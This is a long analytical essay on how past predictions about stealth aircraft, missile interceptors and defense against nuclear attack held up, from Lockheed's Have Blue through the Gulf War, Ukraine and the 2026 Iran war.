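DARPA had given five companies a million dollars each to design a stealthy aircraft. Lockheed was not among them and entered at its own expense. At an outdoor range in the Mojave Desert, a radar operator 1,500 feet from Lockheed's ten-foot model told Rich that it must have fallen off its pole. The operator said he could see the model again after a crow landed on it.

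In March 1976 Lockheed and Northrop took larger models to the Air Force's range at White Sands, New Mexico. The pole that held the models reflected more radar energy than Lockheed's 38-foot model did, and the two companies had to pay about half a million dollars for new poles. Overholser says his model measured about the same as a golf ball, matched the program's predictions and was ten times less visible than Northrop's. A golf ball's outline covers about 14 square centimeters, which is one ten-thousandth of a fighter's cross-section of 14 square meters.

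In an interview quoted in *SENIOR PROM and ACM*, a discussion thread on aviation history, Northrop stealth engineer John Cashen says that the scoring suited Lockheed's design and that Northrop still came close. Another reason Lockheed won, according to *Project Harvey*, is that only Lockheed could predict a shape's radar cross-section by computer.

Overholser also admits that one day's results were too good. Warm air had bent the radar beam away from the model, making its echo look weaker by four decibels, a factor of 2.5. He noticed but said nothing. Rich asked him for the best measurement, bought ball bearings of the matching size and rolled them across generals' desks, saying, "Here's your airplane!" This was poor practice, but it hardly affected the military case, because a factor of 2.5 in cross-section changes detection range by only about 20 percent.

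An adviser to the Air Force accused Lockheed of faking its data. Rich points out that the man had close ties to companies that made jamming equipment, which stealth might make unnecessary. To settle the matter, Rich invited Lindsay Anderson, a radar expert from MIT, to test the model in the late summer of 1976. Anderson brought metal balls ranging from the size of a golf ball down to an eighth of an inch across, and had each one glued to the model's nose. If the model had reflected more radar energy than the ball, its echo would have hidden the ball's. Every ball showed up on radar at its calculated value.

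That answered the first doubt, at least for a wooden model. Rich estimated that half of the Pentagon's radar experts still thought Lockheed could not repeat the result with a real airplane, which needs a cockpit, engines, air intakes and landing-gear doors.

### Have Blue

Lockheed won the contest in April 1976 and built two small test aircraft, code-named Have Blue, for between $30 million and $37 million, depending on the account. Each was 38 feet long, with a 22-foot wingspan and wings swept back more than 70 degrees.

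The aerodynamicists had been right that this was a bad shape for flying. It had little lift for its drag, and it was unstable in pitch, roll and yaw, so even a small disturbance would grow until the aircraft tumbled. A human pilot cannot react fast enough to prevent this. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to a computer, which moves the control surfaces and makes thousands of corrections every second. Lockheed took the flight computer from the F-16, a fighter unstable only in pitch, and rewrote its program to handle all three axes. Johnson's verdict was right only for aircraft with mechanical controls. He was beside the runway when Have Blue took off on December 1, 1977.

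Both aircraft crashed. On May 4, 1978, a hard landing bent the first one's landing gear, and the test pilot, Bill Park, had to eject. On July 11, 1979, the second lost the hydraulic pressure that powered the controls keeping it stable. By then its pilot, Ken Dyson, had flown it 65 times against test radars and had nearly finished the program.

The memoir says Have Blue broke every record for low cross-section, but it gives no figures for the aircraft in flight. Even a small defect could make the aircraft much easier to detect. A radar once picked up Dyson's aircraft at 50 miles because three screws stuck out of its skin by less than an eighth of an inch. If the radar would normally have detected it at five miles, the screws increased its cross-section 10,000-fold.

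Some of Rich's stories should be treated with caution. His book opens with a Marine missile battery failing to detect Have Blue as it passed overhead in August 1979, but the last Have Blue had crashed a month earlier, so the date is probably off by a year.

The Air Force ordered the first five full-size fighters, later named the F-117, in November 1978, before the tests were over. Hans Mark, a physicist who became Secretary of the Air Force, was skeptical and preferred missiles. General Larry Welch, one of the few officers who knew about the project, later admitted that he had no idea whether the concept would work and had trusted the Skunk Works' record. The contract required Lockheed to match the wooden model's radar cross-section or pay to fix the problem. DARPA's *Tacit Blue* says the F-117 became operational in October 1983.

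### Baghdad and Belgrade

*On Optimism About New Military Technologies* counts stealth among the technologies behind the quick victory over Iraq in 1991. F-117s flew about 1,300 sorties in that war, and Iraqi fire never hit one. That record alone is limited evidence that stealth protected them, because at the coalition's average loss rate, about 1.2 ordinary aircraft would have been lost over 1,300 sorties, with roughly a 30 percent chance of losing none. GAO also pointed out that the F-117 flew only at night and at medium altitude, conditions in which other aircraft also suffered few losses.

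But the F-117s attacked the most dangerous targets. On the third day of the war, a large force of F-16s attacked Baghdad in daylight and lost two aircraft. After that, commanders left the center of the city to F-117s and cruise missiles. A countrywide average loss rate therefore understates the risk the F-117s faced.

Rich was certain that the Soviet Union could not "shoot down what they could not see", and that countering stealth would require supercomputers at least 25 years away. On March 27, 1999, the fourth night of NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, a Serbian battery shot down an F-117 near Belgrade with an S-125, a missile the Soviet Union had introduced in 1961.

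The battery's commander, Zoltán Dani, later said that his search radar picked up the aircraft at about 15 miles and his guidance radar locked on at about 8. He switched the radars on only briefly so that NATO could not find them. NATO made his task easier by flying similar routes night after night. Detection at these ranges is consistent with the range law, since stealth reduces the distance at which a radar can detect an aircraft, but not to zero. The loss refuted the claim that stealth aircraft were invulnerable, but it gave much less support to the claim that they were useless, since no other F-117 was ever shot down.

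### Predictions that stealth would be defeated

Many people have made the opposite prediction, that new sensors would soon make stealth worthless. In 2001 the British firm Roke Manor Research said it could track stealth aircraft using signals from mobile-phone masts. Admiral Jonathan Greenert, then head of the US Navy, said in 2015 that "stealth may be overrated", because anything that moves fast through the air gives off heat. Pierre Sprey, a military reformer whose expertise Noahpinion disputes, said even the radars of the Battle of Britain could detect stealth aircraft. Journalists often repeated his claim that the F-35, a stealth fighter, basically did not work, though foreign governments were ordering it faster than Lockheed Martin could build it.

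Of the proposed ways to detect stealth aircraft, long-wave radar has the strongest basis in physics. Tilted panels reflect radar like mirrors only if they are much larger than the wavelength. At a wavelength of 2 meters, about that of Dani's search radar, a tail fin is roughly one wavelength long and scatters energy in every direction. Absorbent coatings also fail at this wavelength, because a simple one has to be about a quarter of a wavelength thick. That is less than a centimeter for a 3-cm wave but half a meter for a 2-meter wave.

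The same long wavelength makes the radar imprecise. A beam's width in radians is roughly the wavelength divided by the width of the antenna. With a 10-meter antenna, a 2-meter wave gives a beam about 11 degrees wide, which covers six miles at a distance of 30 miles. Signal processing can narrow this down considerably, but a missile has to pass within yards of its target. Most systems therefore switch to a short-wave radar, the kind that stealth shaping defeats. Rich conceded in the 1970s that early-warning radars would detect his aircraft, but he was betting that the information could not reach the missile crews in time. A defender can try to get around the imprecision by sending a missile to the right area and letting it search with its own sensor.

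Linked sensors exploit a different weakness, since a receiver in the right place can pick up the radar energy that a tilted panel deflects. This requires many receivers with precisely matched clocks, and each may catch only a brief flash as the aircraft passes.

Heat is harder to hide than a radar echo because an engine has to get rid of it. Heat travels only one way, from the aircraft to the sensor, so an infrared sensor's range falls with the square root of the heat emitted toward it, not with the fourth root of the signature as in radar. Have Blue's designers gave up supersonic speed and afterburners partly to reduce heat, but the F-35 has both. However, clouds and humid air absorb infrared, and a single infrared sensor gives a target's direction but not its distance.

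### Iran, 2025 and 2026

On the night of June 21, 2025, seven B-2s flew to Iran and dropped fourteen 30,000-pound bombs on its nuclear sites. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that he knew of no shots fired at the bombers and that Iran's missile batteries did not appear to have detected them. Iran had a Russian long-wave radar whose makers said in 2020 that it had tracked F-35s. But Israel had spent the previous nine days bombing Iran's air defenses, and more than a hundred other aircraft supported the raid, so nobody can tell how much of the success was due to stealth.

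The war that began on February 28, 2026 was a longer test. The United States lost 39 aircraft, many of them drones, in more than 13,000 sorties over 39 days, according to TWZ's *Operation Epic Fury U.S. Aircraft Losses Visualized* (2026). In March, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had hit an F-35. The American command said only that one had made an emergency landing. In September, a Pentagon inspector general's report confirmed that "enemy fire" had damaged the jet, according to the Taiwanese news report *五角大廈證實美軍 F-35 匿蹤戰機在伊朗上空遭敵火受損* (林, 2026).

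Ordinary combat aircraft fared worse, but not by much. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Aircraft Combat Losses in Operation Epic Fury* lists four F-15Es and an A-10 destroyed. Friendly fire over Kuwait destroyed three of the F-15Es, so two aircraft were lost in combat with Iran, against one F-35 that landed safely. It is impossible to tell from these figures how much stealth helped without knowing how many sorties each type flew and against which defenses. *US aircraft lost or damaged in Iran war nearly doubles* (Scanlon, 2026) reports that by October the agency had raised its count of American aircraft lost or damaged to 81.

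Iran kept shooting at F-35s. The Yeshiva World's *Incident That Alarmed The Pentagon* (2026) relays an Axios report that an Iranian battery fired a missile at one protecting ships in the Strait of Hormuz. In September the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Baqer Qalibaf, declared that the era of F-35s being "hunted down" had begun, according to *‘Live with it’* (2026) from Iran's state-run Press TV. One confirmed hit in a war of this size is far too little to support his claim, though it shows that a modern stealth fighter can be hit. If heat rather than radar gave the aircraft away, the hit would not show that anyone had solved the radar problem, and it would support Greenert's warning more than Sprey's.

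## The verdict that a missile could not hit a missile

In 2026, American and allied interceptors destroyed most of the ballistic missiles that Iran fired at its neighbors. Twenty years earlier, many commentators doubted that such interceptors would ever work. The blogger Matt Yglesias wrote in 2006 that missile defense "doesn't work and never has" and that "the odds of it ever working seem bad", because missiles are small and fast and leave the defender little time. The economist Noah Smith quotes him in an April 2024 post on his blog, Noahpinion. Smith had believed the same thing, and he partly blames the MIT physicist Theodore Postol, the expert whom journalists quoted most.

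Postol's own claims each concerned one weapon or one kind of sensor. In 1992 he said the Patriot interceptor had hit few or none of its targets in the Gulf War. In 2002 he wrote in *MIT Technology Review* that infrared sensors could not measure the temperature of objects in space near the Earth, because radiation reflected from the planet contaminates the signal. In 2014 he said Israel's Iron Dome hardly ever destroyed a rocket's warhead. These claims were narrower than the popular version, that nobody can hit a bullet with a bullet, which was a component claim about every interceptor anyone might build.

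### How an interceptor finds its target

The speeds are discouraging. The Scuds that Iraq fired in 1991 were still moving at about 2 km a second when they were 10 to 12 km above the ground. According to *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999), a Patriot of that period had to explode within 5 to 10 meters of its target to destroy it. The Patriot flew at up to 1.5 km a second, so the two missiles could close at 3.5 km a second and cross 10 meters in about three thousandths of a second. The fuse had to fire within that time.

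A hit-to-kill interceptor has no fuse to time, but it has to hit the target directly, and ground radar cannot aim it precisely enough to do that. A missile coasting through space follows a predictable path determined by gravity. But if the radar's estimate of its speed is off by one meter per second, the predicted position will be off by 300 meters after five minutes. The radar therefore only has to get the interceptor close enough for a sensor on board, called the seeker, to find the target and guide the interceptor the rest of the way.

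The comparison with a bullet fails because an interceptor can steer. Sailors know that another ship is on a collision course if its bearing stays constant while it gets closer. Interceptors are guided by the same rule. When the seeker detects that the target's bearing is drifting, the interceptor's computer fires thrusters or moves fins until the drift stops.

Suppose an interceptor and a warhead are closing at 6.5 km a second, and the seeker finds the warhead ten seconds before impact, at a distance of 65 km. The computer works out that the interceptor will miss by 500 meters. Moving sideways by a distance d in a time t takes an acceleration of

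a = 2d/t²,

which is 10 meters per second squared here, or about 1 g. If the seeker had found the warhead with only one second left, the same correction would have taken 100 g.

The seeker also locates the target more precisely as it approaches. A bearing error of a ten-thousandth of a radian puts the target's position off by 6.5 meters at 65 km, but by 65 cm at 6.5 km. With one second left, the interceptor can still correct a 6.5-meter error by accelerating at 1.3 g. High speed makes interception harder mainly by leaving less time, so the interceptor needs a seeker that can find the right object early.

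### The first collisions

In March 1961, a Soviet V-1000 interceptor destroyed the warhead of a medium-range missile with a spray of metal pellets. The US Army later attempted a direct collision in its Homing Overlay Experiment. *The Homing Overlay Experiment* (2007), an article in the Army newspaper The Eagle, describes an interceptor that carried a computer and a cooled infrared sensor to detect the warm target against cold space. Just before impact, it unfolded a 13-foot net of spokes so that it could still hit the target if its aim was off by a few feet.

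The Army's first three attempts to hit a mock warhead with an interceptor missed. On June 10, 1984, it launched another mock warhead from California toward Kwajalein Atoll in the Pacific, 4,500 miles away, and about 20 minutes later launched an interceptor from Kwajalein. The two collided above the atmosphere at a closing speed of more than four miles a second.

In August 1993 *The New York Times* reported a charge that the Army had rigged the test. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on 'Star Wars,' Paper Says*, scientists on the project said the purpose was to keep money coming from Congress. Congress's auditor, the GAO, investigated, and its *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed part of the story. The Pentagon had planned to make near misses look like hits to mislead the Soviet Union, but it dropped the plan before the third test. In the fourth, the interceptor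 did hit the target, guided by its own infrared sensor. The target carried a radar beacon, but according to The Eagle this was for tracking from the ground, and the interceptor had no receiver for it.

However, the Pentagon had made the target easier to see in infrared and had not told Congress. GAO considered the brighter target a reasonable precaution with an unproven sensor. The Army's article quotes GAO's conclusion that nobody rigged the test but does not mention that the target had been made brighter. One hit in four attempts against such a target is weak evidence that the weapon would be useful, but it refutes the claim that a missile cannot hit a missile.

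Later tests were uneven, and officials sometimes exaggerated the results. The Pentagon's missile-defense office claimed five successes in seven interceptor tests between 1990 and 1992. GAO found that the office had inaccurately described some results from four of those tests, according to Environment Hawaii's *STARS and SDI Programs Come In For Hits from GAO, Congressman*. The Army's Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), a hit-to-kill system, missed in its first six attempts, from 1995 to early 1999, then hit twice that summer.

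By 2002 the dispute among specialists had moved on to how often interceptors hit. The Missile Defense Agency argued that its interceptors had a high success rate once they reached the "endgame", the last moments before impact. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2002) replied that the agency's statistics were inaccurate, that it had mixed short-range defenses with long-range ones, and that the tests did not resemble real use. Yet four years later Yglesias wrote that the system had never hit a target.

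### Patriot in 1991

The Patriot that American crews fired at Iraqi Scuds was designed to shoot down aircraft. Engineers had modified it in the late 1980s to throw heavier fragments at short-range missiles, but it was still not a hit-to-kill weapon. To double the Scuds' range, Iraq had lengthened their fuel tanks and cut the warhead from about 1,000 kg to 300 kg. The modified missiles usually broke up on re-entry, so Patriot crews had to find the warhead among falling wreckage that acted as accidental decoys.

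In March 1991 the Army reported that Patriot had succeeded against 96 percent of the Scuds it engaged. The Army lowered the figure to 69 percent in May and to 59 percent in April 1992. That month Postol told Congress in *Optical Evidence Indicating Patriot High Miss Rates During the Gulf War* (Postol, 1992) that the true rate could be "much lower than 10 percent, possibly even zero".

His evidence was television news footage. The fullest version of the study, Lewis and Postol's (1993) *Video Evidence on the Effectiveness of Patriot during the 1991 Gulf War*, used the Scud's own motion to measure distance. A video camera records 30 frames a second, so a Scud seen from the side moves about 70 meters between frames. Lewis and Postol measured, in these 70-meter steps, how far the Patriot's fireball was from the Scud in the first frame that showed it. The Patriot might have exploded at any moment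 since the previous frame, so the measurement could be off by one step. They therefore counted a clear miss only when they measured three steps or more. The true distance was then at least two steps, or about 140 meters, while a Patriot had to explode within 10 meters of a Scud to destroy it.

By this rule, 24 of the 32 filmed attempts were clear misses. In the other eight, the fireball overlapped the Scud, so the two men looked for signs such as an explosion on the ground. By 1999 they had scored 29 engagements, about two-thirds of the total, and had not found one destroyed warhead.

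Postol also calculated how likely the footage would be if the Army's claimed success rate were right. Crews fired about three Patriots at each Scud. For at least one of three to hit 80 percent of the time, each must hit with a probability of 1 − 0.2^(1/3), or 0.42. At that rate, the chance of filming 25 misses and one hit is less than one in 60,000. This assumes that the films are a random sample and that each Patriot misses independently, which is doubtful when several may be chasing the same piece of wreckage. The calculation therefore makes the footage seem too unlikely, but the direct measurements do not depend on it.

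GAO (1992) soon reported that experts from industry, academia and government considered the videos unreliable. Stein and Kantelis, engineers at Raytheon, which made the Patriot, later wrote a detailed reply with the physicist Peter Zimmerman. In *Response to Science & Global Security Article* (1999), they argued that hardly any interception could have passed all of Postol's tests. Twelve of his 29 failures rested mainly on a flash on the ground, but an intact Scud hits the ground with about 2,300 million joules, twice what its warhead releases, so the impact might cause a flash even if the warhead didn't explode. They also said the Army had recovered Scud wreckage with Patriot damage from two engagements that looked like clear misses on film.

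A panel appointed by the American Physical Society (Sullivan and colleagues) sided with Postol on most of this and found the technical objections "largely wanting". It pointed out that the Army's final figure allowed only 18 failures in 44 engagements, while the films appeared to show at least 26. However, the panel had not analyzed the tapes itself. Its case for treating every flash as an explosion also depends on how the Army counted duds, which Stein and colleagues say the panel misunderstood.

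Even if they are right about the flashes, the engagements counted as failures would only become unknowns. Better evidence comes from sources that did not rely on the videos. Moshe Arens, Israel's defense minister during the war, and Dan Shomron, its chief of staff, both said that Patriot had intercepted at most one Scud over Israel. GAO found strong evidence of a destroyed target in about 9 percent of engagements, and weaker evidence in another 16 percent. Nobody can establish the exact rate, because most Patriot units had no data recorders running, but Postol was right that the official figures were far too high.

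### Iron Dome in 2014

Iron Dome, which Israel first deployed in 2011, fires small guided missiles at short-range rockets. Israel said it stopped about 90 percent of the rockets it engaged. *This Scientist Explains Why Israel's Iron Dome Is Overrated* (Tucker, 2014) reports that Postol thought this claim was close to fraud. He argued that the interceptor explodes beside the rocket and throws fragments sideways, so they can reach the warhead in the rocket's nose only if the interceptor approaches head-on. An interceptor approaching from behind or from the side would damage the tail and let the warhead fall. Judging by photographs and smoke trails, he thought perhaps a fifth of attempts were head-on.

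He put the overall success rate below 5 percent, according to JTA (2014), and credited Israel's low casualties to shelters, warnings and the small size of the rockets. He told Talking Points Memo (2014), "I don't think this is subject to dispute" among people who knew the subject.

Property damage can be used to check Iron Dome's success rate, because shelters protect people but not buildings. During the 2008–09 war in Gaza, before Iron Dome, 617 rockets reached Israel and led to 1,475 damage claims, or 2.4 per rocket. With Iron Dome in use, there were 2.9 claims per rocket in 2012 and about 1.2 in 2014, even though the average rocket in 2014 carried a bigger warhead. The halving of damage between the 2008–09 war and 2014 suggests that Iron Dome stopped at least half of the dangerous rockets in 2014. This measure is crude, because rockets also differ in where they land, but the drop is very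 hard to reconcile with a success rate of 5 percent. The 2012 figure gives Postol some support, because damage per rocket did not fall that year, even though Israel claimed a success rate of roughly 85 percent.

### Ukraine and Iran

By the time Patriot reached Ukraine in 2023, it had a new interceptor, the PAC-3, which carries its own radar seeker and destroys missiles by hitting them. In May of that year, a Ukrainian crew shot down a Kinzhal, an air-launched ballistic missile that Russia had advertised as unstoppable. Patriots have since destroyed many Iskander ballistic missiles too, but not consistently. The *Financial Times* reported that Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles fell from 37 percent in August 2025 to 6 percent in September, apparently because Russia had made its missiles swerve or dive near the end of their flight. These rates also include missiles aimed at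 places no Patriot was defending.

*Missile Defense System (MDS)*, the fiscal year 2025 review by the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, states that the office has no access to the Army's data on Patriot's performance. The office therefore cannot determine how well Patriot has done.

Iran's attack on Israel in April 2024 persuaded Smith and many others that missile defense worked. Iran fired about 120 ballistic missiles, along with 170 drones and 30 cruise missiles, and only a few of the ballistic missiles got through. But American officials said that about half of the ballistic missiles had failed in flight, according to Arms Control Wonk's *Ninety Percent Of The Time, The Missile Works Every Time*. If five got through, the defenders stopped about 92 percent of the 60 that worked. Counting the failures as interceptions raises the rate to 96 percent.

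In October 2024 Iran fired about 200 more missiles, and only about 10 percent failed. Satellite pictures showed some thirty impacts at one Israeli air base. Arms Control Wonk's *A Firstful of Interceptors* assesses the defense using a video that a Jordanian photographer shot from a suburb of Amman, looking west toward Israel. Its count closely matches that of two American physicists, Steve Fetter and David Wright, who concluded that the defense had succeeded at a very difficult job, but in conditions that would not apply to the continental United States.

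During the twelve-day war of June 2025, Iran launched around 550 missiles, and Israel reported stopping 86 percent of those it tried to intercept. *How Did Israel's Missile Defense Perform in the “12-Day War”?* shows why defenders like to fire more than one interceptor at each target. If each interceptor hits 80 percent of the time, the chance of at least one hit is 96 percent with two (1 − 0.2²) and more than 99 percent with three. The calculation assumes that misses are independent. An unexpected maneuver, or the kind of wreckage that confused Patriot in 1991, could make all three miss.

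The war of 2026 produced the highest official interception rates yet. The United Arab Emirates announced that it had detected 137 ballistic missiles on February 28, the first day, and intercepted all but five, which fell in the sea (Binnie, *Iran conflict 2026*, 2026). After a week, it had detected 205 missiles and destroyed 190, while 13 had fallen in the sea and 2 on land (The National, 2026). It had therefore destroyed 93 percent of the missiles it detected, or 99 percent of those it needed to stop if the ones that fell in the sea posed no threat.

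No outsider has confirmed these numbers. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes them as consistent with what Ukraine achieves when it has enough interceptors. The extent of visible damage also supports the general picture, since 190 missiles landing on the Emirates would have been impossible to hide. Iran reportedly fired 650 ballistic missiles at Israel, and The New Arab describes signs that the impact rate there rose late in the war.

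Interception rates also overstate how well the defense protected people on the ground. *The Eroding Shield* (2026), by JINSA, an American group that favors close ties with Israel, found that more than half of the missiles fired at Israel carried cluster munitions, which can scatter over a wide area even after an interception. Slow, cheap drones caused more than twice as many hits as missiles.

### Running out of interceptors

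The defenders used up interceptors much faster than factories could replace them. The true numbers are secret, and published estimates differ. By late July, CSIS analysts estimated that the United States had 759 to 827 Patriot interceptors left, about a third of its prewar stock, and 234 to 278 of its 452 THAAD interceptors, according to Stars and Stripes (2026). *Iran war drained US THAAD and Patriot missile stocks* (Israel National News, 2026) cites a CNN report that nearly 80 percent of the THAAD interceptors were gone but only half of the Patriots.

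A country can run out of interceptors even if they nearly always hit. At two interceptors per target, the Patriots in the CSIS estimate could engage about 400 missiles. CSIS's *Rebuilding U.S. Missile Inventory* projects that both stocks will take three years or more to recover. In the Gulf, Kuwait and the Emirates had used roughly 75 percent of their Patriots and Bahrain 87 percent, according to JINSA estimates cited by the Jerusalem Post.

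### What the critics got wrong

Smith thinks the critics missed how quickly sensors and software were improving. He argues that hitting a missile depends less on a faster rocket than on knowing where the target will be. The arithmetic of homing supports this, since an interceptor whose seeker finds the target ten times earlier needs a hundredth of the acceleration. The PAC-3's onboard seeker is a good example of the improvement in sensors.

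But he infers the progress from the results and gives no measurements of it. The progress also cannot be the whole explanation. The 1984 interceptor already had an infrared seeker and a computer good enough to score a hit, and in 1998 a Pentagon panel blamed THAAD's early misses largely on poor workmanship and a rushed schedule. Yglesias did not need to foresee better software to avoid his mistake, because interceptors had been hitting missiles in tests for 22 years when he wrote.

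The claim that no missile can hit another was therefore false by 1961 for interceptors that spray fragments, and by June 1984 for direct collisions. The wars since 2023 have refuted the broader claim that such weapons would never be useful in battle, at least against conventional missiles with ranges up to about 2,000 km. Postol's estimate for Iron Dome was wrong by a factor of ten or more. His verdict on the Patriot of 1991 holds up well, and the PAC-3's performance in Ukraine doesn't count against it, because the PAC-3 is a different interceptor.

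His 2002 argument about infrared sensors still holds. It concerned telling a warhead from other objects in space, which matters most for defense against ICBMs, and Smith himself concedes that current systems could not stop a Russian or Chinese nuclear attack. Iran's missiles come down at 3 to 4 km a second, while an ICBM warhead arrives at about 7 km a second and may travel among decoys. According to DOT&E, American regional defenses have demonstrated that they can stop only "a small number" of medium- or intermediate-range missiles. DOT&E also credits the separate system that protects the United States with the ability to stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures.

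## The verdict that a country cannot be shielded from a large nuclear attack

Nobody has built a defense that could protect a country's cities against a large nuclear attack. Physicists have argued since the 1960s that nobody will, and they have hardly had to change their argument, even though interceptors, radars and rockets have improved enormously. They accept that one missile can hit another. But they argue that a defense against nuclear weapons must be nearly perfect, that decoys coast through space just as warheads do, that a defender has only a few minutes to intercept a missile before it releases both, and that an attacker can cancel each improvement in the defense for less than the improvement cost.

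### Sentinel and Safeguard

In September 1967 Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense, argued in a speech that a defense against Soviet missiles made no sense, and then announced a smaller one against China. Sentinel, as it was called, would have two kinds of nuclear-armed interceptor. Spartan would explode near incoming warheads in space, and Sprint would attack any that got through in the last seconds of their fall.

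Richard Garwin and Hans Bethe, physicists who had both worked on the hydrogen bomb, answered him in *Scientific American* in March 1968. They argued that even China, which had not yet flown an ICBM, could get past Sentinel cheaply. It could send light decoys along with its warheads, surround them with clouds of fine metal wire that reflect radar, or jam the radars. It could also set off a warhead early, at high altitude, to create a region of charged particles that blocks radar signals.

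In 1969 Bethe told senators that Sentinel's components were "well designed", according to Time's *THE ABM*, and he supported using Sprints to protect the silos of Minuteman ICBMs. He doubted Spartan, which would have to tell real warheads from decoys in space. Sprint could wait until the air had slowed the light decoys and left the heavy warheads in front. Silos are also much easier to protect than cities, because a silo survives anything but a very close hit and the defender can accept losing many of them.

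In March 1969 President Nixon renamed the system Safeguard and assigned it to defend missile silos. A 1972 treaty with the Soviet Union, amended in 1974, limited each country to one site with 100 interceptors. The American site, in North Dakota, reached full strength on October 1, 1975. The House of Representatives voted the next day to close it, and by early 1976 the Army had shut most of it down, after spending about $6 billion.

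By then the Soviet Union was putting several warheads on each of its missiles. Thirteen SS-18s with eight warheads each carry 104 warheads, so Safeguard would have run out of interceptors even if every shot had hit. Its closure supports the critics' argument about cheap responses, but the system was never tested in a real attack.

The Soviet Union built its missile defense site around Moscow, and Russia still operates it. Britain wanted its few missile submarines to be able to threaten the city, so it developed Chevaline, a set of decoys and toughened warheads for its existing missiles. Chevaline took about a decade and cost about £1 billion, even though critics of missile defense often describe decoys as cheap and simple.

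### Star Wars and Nitze's test

In March 1983 President Reagan asked American scientists to find a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The resulting program, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), soon acquired the nickname Star Wars. Its planners hoped to destroy Soviet missiles from space during the boost phase. Bethe, Garwin and colleagues (1984), in *Space-based Ballistic Missile Defense*, judged the program "unlikely ever to protect the entire nation". (The computer scientist David Parnas had a separate objection, which concerned the software.)

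Many of the early designs relied on lasers, which would have needed large mirrors and very high power. A laser beam spreads as it travels, so light of wavelength λ from a mirror of diameter D makes a spot roughly λR/D wide at a distance R. A chemical laser of the 1980s emitted infrared light with a wavelength of 2.7 millionths of a meter, so a ten-meter mirror would produce a spot about 80 cm wide at 3,000 km. If destroying a toughened missile takes 100 million joules per square meter, a 25-megawatt laser could do it in two seconds at that distance. A laser with a hundredth of the power would need more than 200 seconds, which is most or all of the boost phase, to destroy one missile, and the Soviet Union had about 1,400 ICBMs.

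In 1987 a panel of the American Physical Society, the country's main association of physicists, published a study of such beam weapons. It found that chemical lasers had at most a hundredth of the usable power they needed, and that some other beam weapons fell further short. The panel concluded that nobody knew enough to decide whether the weapons were possible, and that finding out would take at least a decade of intensive research. In *APS Report Has Numerous Errors*, the physicist Frederick Seitz called the study unworthy of serious consideration.

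The panel's caution has held up well. The Air Force later flew a megawatt-class laser in a Boeing 747 but gave it up. The US Navy's HELIOS laser has a power of 60 kilowatts, about one four-hundredth of the power in the example, and can destroy only soft targets at short range, such as rubber dinghies.

Paul Nitze, Reagan's adviser on arms control, proposed a test in February 1985 that stated the economic argument clearly. He said a defense had to be able to survive an attack on itself and be "cost effective at the margin", meaning that any addition to it had to cost less than the extra offense needed to overcome it. Reagan made the test official policy.

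SDI never passed that test, and its goal became more modest. By 1991 the first President Bush wanted a defense against at most 200 warheads. It would rely partly on Brilliant Pebbles, a system of many small orbiting interceptors, each with its own sensors. The Clinton administration canceled Brilliant Pebbles in 1993.

### Why 99 percent is not enough

The fullest modern version of the critics' case is the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2022), which the society revised in February 2025. It deliberately considers an attack that is relatively easy to defend against, in which North Korea launches either one ICBM or ten in quick succession at the continental United States, each carrying a single warhead that does not maneuver. The panel concluded that American defenses have a low capability against even this attack and will probably still have a low capability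 in 15 years. Forecasts in this dispute rarely include a date, but this one does, so it can be checked around 2040.

The panel's standard is strict because one warhead over a large city could kill a million people. James Wells, one of the panel's leaders, said at the launch that an effective system is one that lets Americans "feel assured that millions of people will not die" (quoted in Thomas 2022, *Physicists Argue US ICBM Defenses are Unreliable*).

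This standard is very hard to meet. If a defense stops each warhead with probability p, independently of the others, it stops all n warheads with probability pⁿ. With a 99 percent success rate against each of 100 warheads, the chance of stopping them all is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent.

| Chance of stopping each warhead | Chance that none of 10 gets through | Chance that none of 100 gets through | Average number of 100 that get through |
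|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 1 |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Israel and the Gulf states would consider a 90 percent interception rate a triumph against conventional missiles. In an attack with 100 nuclear warheads, the same rate would let ten through. A single Russian submarine can carry about 100 warheads, so this would not be a huge attack.

If most failures come from one cause, such as a hidden flaw in the interceptor, a perfect defense is more likely than if the failures were independent, but far more warheads get through when the defense fails.

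### Decoys in space

The United States has one system for defending its whole territory, the Ground-based Midcourse Defense. Its 44 interceptors, based in Alaska and California, cost about $70 million each and carry hit-to-kill vehicles. The system has destroyed its target in 11 of 20 tests since 1999. In November 2020 a different interceptor, fired from a Navy ship, also destroyed a target with the range of an ICBM. The component claim, that an interceptor cannot hit a warhead, is therefore false even for ICBMs.

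The system claim depends on whether the defender can tell which object to hit. A warhead is about a meter long and, once the engines stop, coasts for 20 to 30 minutes among debris that includes the spent last stage. The attacker can add decoy balloons made of metal-coated plastic, which do not need to look like the warhead. The attacker can also put the warhead inside a balloon, or give every object a different shape, temperature and spin, so that the defender has no standard appearance to look for.

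An interceptor's own sensor detects the objects only about a minute before impact, at first as points of light, and can make out their shapes only in the last few seconds. Air resistance separates light objects from heavy ones, but only about ten seconds before the warhead explodes.

The defender could instead shoot at every object that might be a warhead. The plan is to fire four or five interceptors at each one, so 44 interceptors can deal with nine to eleven objects. A single missile that released one warhead and ten convincing balloons would use up the entire stock. Firing several interceptors at one object also does not help if that object is the wrong balloon.

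The tests provide little evidence about this problem. Testers have made any decoys much brighter or dimmer than the target and programmed the interceptor to use the difference. As of 2021, no test had included what the Pentagon calls complex countermeasures. According to Thomas, the Missile Defense Agency, which runs the program, responded that its recent successes came in "operationally realistic scenarios".

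An attacker can also blind the sensors. A one-megaton explosion 400 km up creates a region of charged particles more than 400 km wide, and radars have trouble tracking anything behind it. The particles absorb radar signals, and the loss in decibels falls with the square of the frequency, so it is about 600 times smaller at 10 gigahertz than at 0.4 gigahertz. But most of the large tracking radars the American system relies on use the lower frequencies.

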